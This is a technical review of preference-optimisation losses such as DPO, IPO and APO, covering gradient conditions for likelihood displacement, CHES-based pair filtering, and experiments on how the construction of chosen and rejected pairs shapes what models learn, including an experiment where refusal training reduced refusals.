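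Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise methods waste some of the model's capacity by continuing to push scores on pairs that it already ranks correctly. Their controlled experiments support this explanation, but the evidence for the ranking of the methods is stronger. Once tuned, DPO, IPO, SimPO and the stripped-down ORPO perform so similarly that the comparison gives developers little reason to choose one loss over another. The comparison did not include SLiC-HF, CPO, DPO with an anchor or SLIME, so it does not test the gains that their developers report. The main instruction-following results also depend on which answers language-model judges prefer, and they do not test refusals.

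A fixed formula may not be ideal for a whole training run. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, separated the two halves of DPO's gradient and measured whether each moved the model towards the answers it would give at the end of training. The measure does not assess whether those answers were good. On new prompts from the training distribution, the chosen half accounted for most of the movement towards the final answers. On prompts from a different data set, the rejected half at first moved the model away from the final answers and later towards them, while the chosen half did the reverse. They then varied the strength of the negative gradient by training stage and report better results in preference alignment, reasoning and tool use.

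### The coefficients side by side

The table lists the objectives that train on chosen and rejected text, with SFT for comparison. The symbol m is the margin in total log-probability, h is the same margin relative to the reference model, and Δ is the margin in average log-probability per token. P+ and P− are geometric means of token probabilities, p is the probability of a single unwanted token, and r+ and r− are the two responses' rewards. Each method has its own β and λ. A dagger marks coefficients that apply to average log-probabilities, which must be divided by the response's length before they can be compared with the others.

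| Objective | a | b | Reference model | Once the pair is well separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 0 | No | Keeps raising the chosen response |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 1 | No | Keeps lowering the rejected response at full strength |
| Unlikelihood training† | 1 | βp/(1 − p) | No | SFT remains |
| ExMATE† | 1 | βP− | No | SFT remains |
| DPO | βσ(−βh) | Same as a | Yes | Both fade but never reach zero |
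| IPO | ½ − βh | Same as a | Yes | Both reach zero, then reverse |
| Contrastive Policy Gradient | r+ − r− − βh | Same as a | Yes | Both reach zero at a gap set by the rewards, then reverse |
| SimPO† | βσ(γ − βΔ) | Same as a | No | Both fade |
| SLiC-HF | 1 if m < δ, otherwise 0 | Same as a | No | SFT on y<sub>ref</sub> remains, with weight λ |
| CPO | 1 + βσ(−βm) | βσ(−βm) | No | SFT remains |
| DPO with an anchor | βσ(−βh) + α/n+ | βσ(−βh) | Yes | SFT remains, with weight α/n+ |
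| ORPO† | 1 + λσ(−u)/(1 − P+) | λσ(−u)/(1 − P−) | No | SFT remains |
| ASFT† | 1 + λ | λP−/(1 − P−) | No | SFT remains, with weight 1 + λ |
| SLIME† | λ<sub>w</sub> + g | g − s<sub>t</sub> | No | The anchor raises the chosen response and the stabiliser raises unlikely rejected tokens |

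## Why the chosen response can become less likely

An objective can put a positive coefficient on the chosen response's gradient and still make that response less likely, which is the likelihood displacement described earlier. The usual explanation is that both responses' probabilities depend on the same parameters, so a step that changes one also changes the other. The two responses answer the same prompt, generally in similar language and in the same format, so their gradients overlap, and subtracting the rejected gradient cancels part of the chosen one. A loss that depends only on the margin, as DPO's does, will not correct this.

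Although the chosen and rejected responses always share parameters, developers can choose pairs that overlap less or change the loss to keep the chosen response from becoming less likely.

### The condition for the chosen response to rise

Let g+ and g− be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A contrastive step of size η changes the parameters by η(a g+ − b g−). If the step is small, each log-probability changes by roughly the inner product of its own gradient with this change. The inner product ⟨u, v⟩ multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the results, so it is large when long vectors point the same way. This gives

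$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) \approx \eta\left(a\,\|g^+\|^2 - b\,\langle g^+, g^-\rangle\right)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) \approx \eta\left(a\,\langle g^+, g^-\rangle - b\,\|g^-\|^2\right)$$

where ‖g‖ is the norm, or length, of a gradient. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* calls this dependence of each response on the other's gradient "gradient entanglement". When a = b, as in DPO, the chosen response rises only if ⟨g+, g−⟩ is smaller than ‖g+‖², and the rejected response falls only if ⟨g+, g−⟩ is smaller than ‖g−‖². Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the margin changes by ηa‖g+ − g−‖², which is never negative. The loss therefore improves whether or not the chosen response does.

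The inner product equals the two norms multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so the chosen response becomes less likely when the cosine exceeds ‖g+‖/‖g−‖. A cosine cannot exceed one, so this can happen only if the rejected gradient is longer than the chosen gradient, however much the two overlap. If the chosen gradient is longer and the overlap is strong enough, both responses become more likely, which is a different failure when the aim is to stop a harmful answer.

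*A Common Pitfall* reports that the rejected gradient is often larger than the chosen one. The softmax formula suggests that this happens because a token's gradient at the logits grows as the token becomes less likely, and a longer response sums more of these gradients. Training itself can widen the gap, because it makes the rejected response's tokens less likely.

Suppose the chosen gradient has norm 1, the rejected gradient has norm 2, and the cosine between them is 0.8. Their inner product is then 1.6. The table shows the change in each log-probability per unit of step size.

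| Update | a | b | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the chosen response | 1 | 0 | +1.0 | +1.6 | −0.6 |
| Equal contrast | 1 | 1 | −0.6 | −2.4 | +1.8 |
| With an anchor of weight 0.6 | 1.6 | 1 | 0 | −1.44 | +1.44 |
| With an anchor of weight 1 | 2 | 1 | +0.4 | −0.8 | +1.2 |
| With an anchor of weight 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 | +0.9 | 0 | +0.9 |
| With an anchor of weight 2 | 3 | 1 | +1.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |

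The equal contrast widens the margin fastest, but it makes both responses less likely. Adding an anchor makes the chosen response more likely once the anchor's weight exceeds 0.6, but above 1.5 it makes the rejected response more likely too. *A Common Pitfall* points out that setting a/b to ‖g−‖/‖g+‖, which is 2 here, always makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. In the first row, the rejected response becomes more likely, as Hong and colleagues saw under plain SFT.

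These figures describe one small step on one pair. In a real batch, the other pairs also change the likelihood of both responses, and an optimiser such as RMSprop rescales each parameter's gradient, which changes the inner product. The predictions still fit the results when the researchers trained Mistral 7B to summarise Reddit posts. The chosen and rejected summaries became less likely together under DPO, while the chosen summaries became steadily more likely under CPO, SLiC-HF and two other methods with an anchor.

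The condition can also change during a run. *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same expressions and tracks them during DPO training of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The chosen response's log-probability rose slowly and then fell, and ‖g+‖² − ⟨g+, g−⟩ started positive and turned negative.

They also claim that a DPO step never narrows the gap between the two raw probabilities, but this is guaranteed only for log-probabilities. If the chosen response in the example starts at 0.5 and the rejected one at 0.01, the equal contrast narrows the gap because it lowers the chosen response's probability by 0.30 per unit of step and the rejected one's by only 0.024.

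### The words that two responses share

If the coefficients are equal, the gradients from the two responses cancel as long as the responses are identical. Problems begin after the first difference, as with the answers "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" and "Negative sentiment based on my judgement". The update raises the probability of "sentiment" after "Positive" and lowers it after "Negative". The model processes these two contexts similarly, so the opposing changes act on nearly the same parameters.

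Suppose the model gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.9 after the chosen opening and 0.7 after the rejected one. The chosen half of the gradient pushes the word's logit up by 0.1, and the rejected half pushes it down by 0.3. If each push applied fully in both contexts, the net change would be −0.2. *A Common Pitfall* proves a similar result for two responses that differ in a single word, assuming the model predicts the shared words more confidently after the chosen word than after the rejected one. The chosen word gains probability, but every shared word after it loses some, so the whole chosen response becomes less likely if the shared ending is long enough.

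One experiment tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets, using answers of different lengths. When the answer was only "Positive" or "Negative", the gradients for the chosen and rejected answers soon pointed in opposing directions, and the chosen answer became more likely. The chosen answer became less likely when both answers continued with "sentiment", and its probability fell further when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". At the level of individual tokens, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" had a negative inner product, while those for some of the shared words had a cosine similarity close to one.

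### Where the lost probability goes

When both responses in a pair lose probability, other responses gain it. Ren and Sutherland describe a squeezing effect, in which a negative gradient moves probability to the most likely alternative. They use it to explain why running DPO for too long makes even the desired responses less likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that training the 410-million-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's preference data with standard DPO lowered the log-probability of chosen responses by 11.90 and that of rejected responses by 26.35, while raising that of the model's most likely output by 5.85. The margin between chosen and rejected responses grew by 14.45, so the loss still improved.

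Some papers, including *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), use "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" as synonyms. It is clearer to use "displacement" for the observed fall in the chosen response's likelihood and "squeezing" for one explanation of it. The 2026 paper attributes squeezing to negative gradients making the model's errors grow quickly in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. Its remedy is to compute each update at a nearby point where the loss is higher, which discourages movement into sharply curved regions.

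In a small experiment, Jian and colleagues sampled 500 answers to 11 × 12 from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They chose five correct answers that the model was likely to give as the chosen set and five wrong ones as the rejected set, leaving the model's single most likely answer out of both. DPO raised the probability of the chosen answers and lowered that of the rejected ones, but the excluded answer also became more likely. Jian and colleagues conclude that the probability removed from rejected answers goes mainly to answers the model was already likely to give.

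Meaning matters as well as starting probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, explain this with the last step of a language model's computation. The model summarises the text so far in a vector h, the hidden embedding, and stores another vector W<sub>k</sub>, the unembedding, for every token k. The token's logit is their inner product. For a pair of single-token answers, the gradient of the margin with respect to h is W<sub>+</sub> − W<sub>−</sub>. A step of size η along it changes the logit of every token k by

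$$\eta\,\langle W_k,\; W_{+} - W_{-}\rangle$$

Suppose the model should prefer "No" to "Never", and the unembeddings of "No", "Never" and "Yes" differ only along one direction, which represents agreement. "No" has the value −1 there, "Never" −2 and "Yes" +1. "No" minus "Never" is +1, so the step moves h towards agreement. With η = 1, the logit of "No" falls by 1, that of "Never" falls by 2, and that of "Yes" rises by 1. If their probabilities were 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10 before the step, they are 0.53, 0.01 and 0.46 after it. "No" has become more likely relative to "Never", but its own probability has fallen because "Yes" has become much more likely.

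Razin and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They used prompts that state an opinion and ask whether the model agrees, fine-tuned each model on the preferred one-word answers, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the chosen token's probability before training and at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Chosen / rejected | Chosen token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
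|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and "No" with a leading space |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes" and "Yeah", and variants of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No" and "Never", and variants of "sure" |

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that become more likely are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. The third row is benign, even though the chosen response's probability fell the most there, because the output is still "yes" in a different spelling. In most catastrophic cases, the chosen and rejected answers had similar meanings. Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, long responses or many training examples, but none of these applies to a single prompt with one-word answers.

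The shift of probability toward an opposite answer can be temporary. When OLMo-1B was trained with IPO instead of DPO to prefer "No" over "Never", its probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.50 after 25 steps. By step 100, almost all the probability had moved to "no" with a leading space, so stopping at step 25 would have produced a far worse model.

### Predicting displacement from similarity

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts which pairs will cause displacement. They treat each hidden embedding as freely adjustable, which removes the network's architecture from the problem, and analyse an infinitely small training step. The result contains inner products between the hidden embeddings of the two responses, with coefficients that turn out to be mostly positive in real models. Setting all the coefficients to one gives the centred hidden embedding similarity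 (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle S^+, S^-\rangle - \|S^+\|^2$$

S+ is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the tokens of the chosen response, and S− is the same sum for the rejected response. The score has the same form as the gradient condition, with these sums in place of gradients. Computing it takes one pass over the data before training.

To test the score, they ranked the UltraFeedback pairs by it and took 512 pairs from around each of five points, from the lowest score to the highest. They ran DPO on each subset separately. For every model, chosen responses gained probability in low-scoring subsets and lost more probability in subsets with higher scores. Neither edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other) nor the similarity of the responses' final embeddings predicted displacement. The edit distance result limits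 how far the sentiment experiment generalises, because counting shared words predicts little for ordinary chat answers.

CHES scores depend partly on length. Nearly all hidden embeddings in current models have positive inner products with one another, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. One high-scoring pair contained two tutorials for the same braided hairstyle, a chosen one of 268 tokens and a rejected one of 564. In a low-scoring pair, the chosen response was a 508-token soup recipe and the rejected one was a 16-token non-answer. This dependence on length is consistent with the gradient condition, in which a larger gradient for the rejected response makes displacement more likely, but the test did not compare CHES with a ranking by length alone.

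### Refusal training that lowered the refusal rate

The most serious result in the paper comes from an attempt to make two chat models refuse unsafe prompts more often. Razin and colleagues took prompts from SORRY-Bench, a set built to test refusals, and sampled two responses to each from the model they were about to train. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. When both responses had the same label, a reward model picked the better one. The researchers then used DPO to train each model on 85 per cent of its pairs.

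The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Rates on the held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness does not explain the drop.

The training pairs caused this. Both models already refused most of the prompts, so for more than 70 per cent of them the chosen and rejected responses were both refusals. One prompt asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Both responses declined in a sentence and offered other help, in almost the same words. After training, Llama wrote the email. As with "No" and "Never", making one refusal less likely had made refusals in general less likely.

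Razin and colleagues compared three remedies. The first added an SFT term on the chosen response. The second replaced the pairs with human-labelled responses from a varied set of models. The third kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, calculated from average embeddings to avoid favouring any response length.

| Training | Chosen log-probability, Gemma | Chosen log-probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
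|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an anchor | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not drop |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not drop |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the anchor |

The filter mostly removed pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers, and training on either kind alone also lowered the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15 per cent of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more lowered the refusal rate again. Some of the benefit could come from training on less data, but the equal-sized UltraFeedback subsets suggest that the selection itself matters. Since the judge had already labelled every response, a developer could also use a simpler filter that keeps only pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer.

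The filtered models refused more even though their chosen responses became much less likely. The log-probability of the chosen response was therefore a poor guide to the behaviour the training was meant to change. An anchor completely reversed the fall in probability but produced the smaller gain in refusals.

The experiment does not imply that DPO usually weakens refusals. It used two fairly small models that already refused most of the prompts, and trained them on pairs that most people would consider a poor way to teach refusal. But such pairs arise by default when a developer samples two answers from a safety-trained model and has a reward model rank them. The experiment measured refusals only on unsafe prompts, so the filtering that raised the refusal rate could also have made the models refuse more harmless requests. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has worked well for general instruction-following,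 where they expect displacement to be mostly benign, and they leave open whether CHES filtering helps there.

### Bilevel training and token weights

Filtering discards most of the data. Jian and colleagues keep every pair and change the optimisation instead. Their method, stable preference optimisation, is bilevel, which means that one optimisation problem contains another. The inner problem fits the model's main weights to good answers by SFT. The outer problem applies DPO, mainly through a small set of added weights called an adapter. They solve the two together by minimising

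$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\left(L_{\text{SFT}} - L^*_{\text{SFT}}\right) + \gamma \max\left(0,\; \|g^-\| - \|g^+\|\right)$$

L\*<sub>SFT</sub> is the lowest SFT loss that the main weights could reach with the current adapter. The algorithm estimates it by taking a few SFT steps on a copy of those weights. This estimate is a constant for the main weights, so the λ term gives them an ordinary anchor. For the adapter, the estimate partly cancels the anchor. The λ term therefore differs less from DPO with an anchor than readers might expect from the word "bilevel".

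The last term, which is newer, penalises a rejected gradient that is longer than the chosen one, a condition that displacement requires. Jian and colleagues' bounds imply that when the chosen gradient is longer, the chosen response is certain to become more likely, but the rejected one is no longer certain to become less likely. This contradicts their description of the term as a safeguard against the rejected response becoming more likely. The term also takes a lot of computation, because minimising the norm of a gradient requires second derivatives.

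| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 5.1% |
| SFT | 44.3% | 50.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 35.4% | 49.6% |
| SFT, then stable preference optimisation | 49.3% | 54.4% |

Ordinary DPO erased all of Qwen's gains from SFT, and the new method added about four to five points to each model's SFT score. The comparison leaves out DPO with an anchor, which clearly beat plain DPO on GSM8K in Pang and colleagues' experiments, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the anchor. Llama's starting score is so low that it probably reflects the format of the answers more than the model's arithmetic.

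Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, work at the level of single tokens. Like SLIME, their method tries to spare the useful parts of a rejected response. It gives each rejected token a weight w<sub>t</sub>, which multiplies b at that token. To find it, they take the inner product of the token's gradient with the gradient of the paired chosen response, and another with the average chosen gradient over the whole data set. The larger of the two is the score s<sub>t</sub>, and

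$$w_t = \sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'} |s_{t'}|}\right)$$

The inner product ⟨g+, g−⟩ in the gradient condition is a sum over the rejected tokens. The method in effect finds the tokens that contribute most to that sum and penalizes them less. It adjusts the chosen gradient so that a few surprising words do not dominate it, and it computes all the scores once, before training, using a small adapter instead of all the parameters. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* develops a related score for identifying harmful tokens before each GRPO update.

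In tests on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model with about 209,000 pairs, the new method beat DPO by an average of 0.97 points across 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. It beat the best competing method by 0.65 points. Lowering β, which lets the model move further from the reference, made DPO's results much worse, while the new method's results kept improving.

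The formula for w<sub>t</sub> suggests another explanation for part of this. The fraction inside the sigmoid always lies between −1 and 1, so the weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73. A token unrelated to the chosen response gets 0.5, and even the most harmful token loses about a quarter of its usual penalty. The method therefore roughly halves b across the whole rejected response. In the example with norms 1 and 2, halving b for every token without using any scores changes the chosen response's movement from −0.6 to +0.2 per unit of step. A run with a constant weight of 0.5 would separate the benefit of choosing tokens from the benefit of a weaker negative gradient. None of the 11 benchmarks measures refusals.

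### When a falling probability is harmless

The probability of one exact text is a poor measure of how a model behaves. A 40-token refusal with a log-probability of −20 has about two chances in a billion of appearing word for word. Training could make it a thousand times less likely without noticeably changing how often the model refuses, as long as the lost probability goes to other refusals. The filtered models of Razin and colleagues fit this pattern, as do the AIPO experiments described earlier.

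There is also a statistical reason to expect some decline. Developers often fine-tune on the chosen responses first and use the result as the reference model, so the chosen responses resemble samples from it. Over such samples, the average change in log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \le 0$$

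Any change to the model's distribution, even an improvement, makes this average negative. *MaPPO* (2025) attributes the argument to later work by Rafailov and colleagues, who concluded that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of the chosen response. "Inevitably" is too strong, because the result depends on chosen responses being typical of the reference model. In the refusal experiment, DPO raised the probability of human-labelled responses that had come from other models. The argument also doesn't show which responses become more likely, so it can't be used to distinguish benign from catastrophic displacement.

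How much a drop in the chosen response's probability matters depends on what that response represents. If both responses were sampled from the model and the chosen one is only less bad, there is no reason to make it more likely. *A Common Pitfall* contrasts this case with chosen responses that are worth reproducing, such as solutions written by people or a much stronger model, where a drop means the model is losing something it should have kept. For refusals, the relevant measure is the combined probability of every acceptable way to refuse. A developer can estimate this by sampling several answers to each harmful prompt and counting the refusals.

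## How the choice of pairs decides what is learned

Razin and colleagues raised the refusal rate by discarding most of their pairs while keeping DPO's loss unchanged. The choice of pairs matters because the update reflects every difference between the two responses. A developer may prefer an answer because it refuses, but if that answer is also longer, more formal and formatted as a list, training makes all of these traits more likely.

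### One difference or three

Suppose a simplified model scores each response y on a few traits φ(y), and w holds the weight of each trait:

$$\log \pi_w(y \mid x) = w \cdot \varphi(y) - \log Z(x)$$

As in the derivation of DPO, the normalising term log Z(x) cancels in the margin:

$$\nabla_w\left[\log \pi_w(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi_w(y^- \mid x)\right] = \varphi(y^+) - \varphi(y^-)$$

When the chosen and rejected responses have equal coefficients, a training step changes the weight for each trait in proportion to how much the two responses differ in that trait. The formula does not distinguish the difference the developer cared about from any other.

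A request for help tricking the user's grandmother could be given either of two pairs. In the matched pair, the chosen response is a short, informal refusal and the rejected response is a short, informal scam message. The mixed pair has the same scam message, but its refusal is formal and uses a numbered list.

| Trait | Difference in the matched pair | Difference in the mixed pair |
|---|---|---|
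| Declines the request | 1 | 1 |
| Formal tone | 0 | 1 |
| Numbered list | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the user asks for a text warning his grandmother about scams, and the model is equally likely to write an informal message or a formal numbered list. A step of size 1 on the matched pair leaves the two equally likely. The same step on the mixed pair raises the log-odds of the formal list by 2, which raises its probability from 50 to 88 per cent, even though both pairs discourage the scam equally.

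Training reinforces traits that are usually stronger in the chosen response than in the rejected one, even if nobody intended to teach them, because their effects add up over the data set. Differences that go each way equally often average out.

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) show how much a model can change when its training pairs differ in one consistent way. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on pairs of answers that differed in the number of sections with bold headings, then counted the sections in its answers to new prompts.

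| Training | Sections in the chosen response | Sections in the rejected response | Sections the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on answers with three sections reduced the number of sections the model wrote, because it already wrote more than three. DPO on pairs where the chosen response had three sections and the rejected one had two increased the number nearly fourteenfold, until almost every word was a heading. The pairs determine which way the model changes but not how far, so an accidental difference between chosen and rejected responses could grow in the same way if it is equally consistent across pairs.

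Developers can build pairs that are nearly matched. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), a study that plants known quirks in models to test interpretability tools, describes a set of pairs in which the two responses differ only in one false fact. But to build such pairs, a developer must know in advance which trait to change, and most preference data come from comparing whole answers.

### Where pairs come from

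| Source | How the pair arises | Differences that can come with it |
|---|---|---|
| Human ranking | People compare two answers, which may come from different writers or models | Topic, tone, length and structure |
| A model judge, with answers from several models | A strong model scores the answers, and a high-scoring one becomes the chosen response | The habits of each model and the preferences of the judge |
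| A stronger against a weaker model | The stronger model's answer is always the chosen response | Any consistent difference in style between the two models |
| Minimal revision | A person or a strong model improves one answer | Whatever the reviser changes or adds |
| Samples from the model itself | A judge ranks two answers from the model in training | Fewer differences in style, but often only a small one in quality |

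Two responses compared by human judges can still differ in many ways besides the one that matters. In the Stanford Human Preferences data set, for example, the two responses are replies to the same Reddit post and may have little else in common. Sampling responses from the model has the separate advantage that they are on-policy, at least at the start of training.

### Revising one answer

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues tested whether training gives better results when the chosen and rejected responses have fewer irrelevant differences. Their method, Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), uses an answer from the model being trained as the rejected response. GPT-4 Turbo then makes as few changes as possible to improve the answer's clarity, correctness and engagement, and the edited version becomes the chosen response.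 In one example, the revision corrected a count of Paris restaurants from two to three and kept most of the original answer.

The experiments compared CLAIR with three other ways of making pairs, each using 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. In two, a judge chose between answers, which came from Llama 3 8B Instruct (the model being trained) in one case and from other models in the other. In the third, called Stronger Preferred, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a new answer instead of revising Llama's, as in CLAIR. In both CLAIR and Stronger Preferred, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen response and Llama wrote the rejected one, so the main difference between the two methods is how closely the responses in a pair match.

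Each training run lasted 18 passes over the data. The table gives the average change in score over the 18 checkpoints on the June and August 2024 versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Word overlap is the percentage of all distinct tokens in the two responses that appear in both. APO-zero and APO-down are new losses explained below.

| Pairs | Word overlap | SFT | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
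|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged answers from other models | 18% | −1.6 / +0.4 | −0.7 / +2.9 | −2.0 / +1.3 | +0.6 / +3.5 |
| Judged answers from Llama itself | 39% | −0.9 / +2.6 | +0.6 / +2.7 | 0.0 / +2.2 | +1.6 / +3.1 |
| CLAIR | 43% | −1.6 / +0.9 | −1.7 / +2.8 | +2.9 / +4.4 | −5.2 / −3.6 |
| Stronger Preferred | 24% | +0.5 / +2.7 | −6.9 / −4.4 | −2.7 / −12.0 | −12.5 / +0.2 |

GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answers were the best data for SFT but the worst for DPO. They were good enough to imitate, but they differed from the Llama answers they were paired with in too many ways unrelated to quality. This is strong evidence that a pair can be poor training data for DPO even when its chosen response is good.

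The evidence that revision beats ordinary judging is weaker. With DPO, CLAIR had no clear advantage over the judged pairs on either version of the test. Its average gains beat those of both judged sets on both versions only with APO-zero and KTO-pair. KTO-pair, which the table omits, is a loss adapted from Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO). The headline gain of 7.65 points, from a starting score of 41.45, comes from the best of the 18 checkpoints, selected by their scores on the same test. On AlpacaEval 2, training on judged pairs of Llama's own answers gave the best result, a gain of 7.6 points, compared with 5.1 for CLAIR with APO-zero.

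### Matching the loss to the quality of the chosen response

A preference label shows only that one response is better than another. If a model usually writes responses worth 9 out of 10, and a pair contains an 8 and a 6, making the 8 more likely could make the model worse. About 80 per cent of the chosen responses in the off-policy data (the judged responses from other models) came from models ranked below Llama 3 8B.

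Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) lets the developer choose whether the chosen response should become more or less likely. Write r+ and r− for β times each response's log-ratio to the reference model, so that r+ − r− = βh. The two losses are

$$L_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r^+) + \sigma(r^-), \qquad L_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r^+) - \sigma(r^+ - r^-)$$

The derivative of σ(u) is σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), or δ(u) for short. It peaks at 0.25 when u = 0 and falls towards zero on both sides. Differentiating the losses gives these coefficients:

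| Loss | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| APO-zero | βδ(r+) | βδ(r−) |
| APO-down | β[δ(βh) − δ(r+)] | βδ(βh) |

APO-zero starts with equal weights, a = b = β/4, but the two then shrink independently. If r+ has fallen to −1 and r− to −3, a is more than four times b, so the update mainly raises the chosen response's probability back up. DPO would still weight both responses equally.

APO-down starts with a = 0 and b = β/4, so at first it only pushes down the rejected response. As the margin grows, a can turn negative. With r+ = 0 and r− = −1, for example, a is −0.05β and b is 0.20β, so the update pushes both responses down, the rejected one harder. Like SLIME, this loss falls outside the general form.

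D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend APO-zero when the chosen responses are better than the model's own answers, and APO-down when they are worse. The CLAIR results clearly fit this rule, since the chosen responses are improved versions of Llama's and APO-zero did far better than APO-down. The results on the off-policy pairs fit it too. On judged pairs of Llama's own answers, APO-zero had the higher peak score but APO-down had the higher average. On Stronger Preferred, where APO-zero should do better under the rule, each method scored higher on one of the two versions of the test.

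The rule is therefore a reasonable starting point, but the experiment used only one model and a fixed β of 0.1. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned every method in their comparison and found that APO-zero scored slightly below DPO. When some chosen responses in a data set are better than the model's and others are worse, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest using a reward model to select the loss for each pair.

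### Learning from two weak answers

Geng and colleagues argue that a pair can improve a model even when the model could already write a better answer than either response. They call this the delta learning hypothesis, where the delta is the difference in quality between the two responses. To test it, they removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. They also made pairs in which Llama 3.1 8B's own answer was the chosen response and the 3B model's answer was the rejected one. They report scores averaged over eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, instruction-following and other abilities.

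| Model and pairs | Before | SFT on the chosen responses | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, filtered UltraFeedback | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, filtered UltraFeedback | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, its own answers over the 3B model's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

SFT consistently lowers scores and DPO consistently raises them, though the drops are mostly larger than the gains. Reversing the labels in the last experiment lowered the score to 63.2, so the gain did not come merely from running DPO.

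The effect was larger on a model that had been through SFT but not preference training. At that stage, Tülu 3 8B averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. Its developers raised the average to 63.0 by preference training on answers from strong models, which GPT-4o scored at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues used the same prompts, but the chosen answer always came from Qwen 2.5 3B and the rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Training on these pairs raised the average to 63.4, although the 3B model itself averages only 57.5. The 0.4-point difference is too small to show that the weaker data are better, but they matched the original result without a strong model or a judge, which is a substantial saving.

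They also prove a version of the claim for logistic regression. Here a model is a vector, and its accuracy depends on the cosine α between that vector and the correct one, θ*. Let θ<sub>c</sub> and θ<sub>r</sub> be the unit vectors of the models that supply the chosen and rejected labels. Training moves the student in the direction θ<sub>c</sub> − θ<sub>r</sub>, and

$$\langle \theta_c - \theta_r,\; \theta^* \rangle = \alpha_c - \alpha_r$$

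The difference between the two teachers points the right way whenever the first is more accurate than the second, even if both are weak. Teachers with cosines of 0.5 and 0.3 are right 67 and 60 per cent of the time, yet their difference points the right way for a student with a cosine of 0.8, which is right 80 per cent of the time. Mistakes shared by both teachers cancel out. The remaining mistakes can still harm the student if they resemble its own, and the proof requires this harm to be smaller than the useful signal. This condition usually holds for random errors in many dimensions, but language models trained on similar text may share errors.

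With pairs from 21 combinations of Qwen models, results improved as the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses grew, but levelled off once the chosen responses scored about 0.55 points higher on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Tülu got worse when the chosen responses came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion one. Both responses were much better than Tülu's own answers, and both became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that training against the rejected responses suppressed good behaviour.

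These results complicate the advice to add an anchor, because with weak pairs the anchor would train the model to imitate the chosen responses, which is what lowered the scores under SFT.

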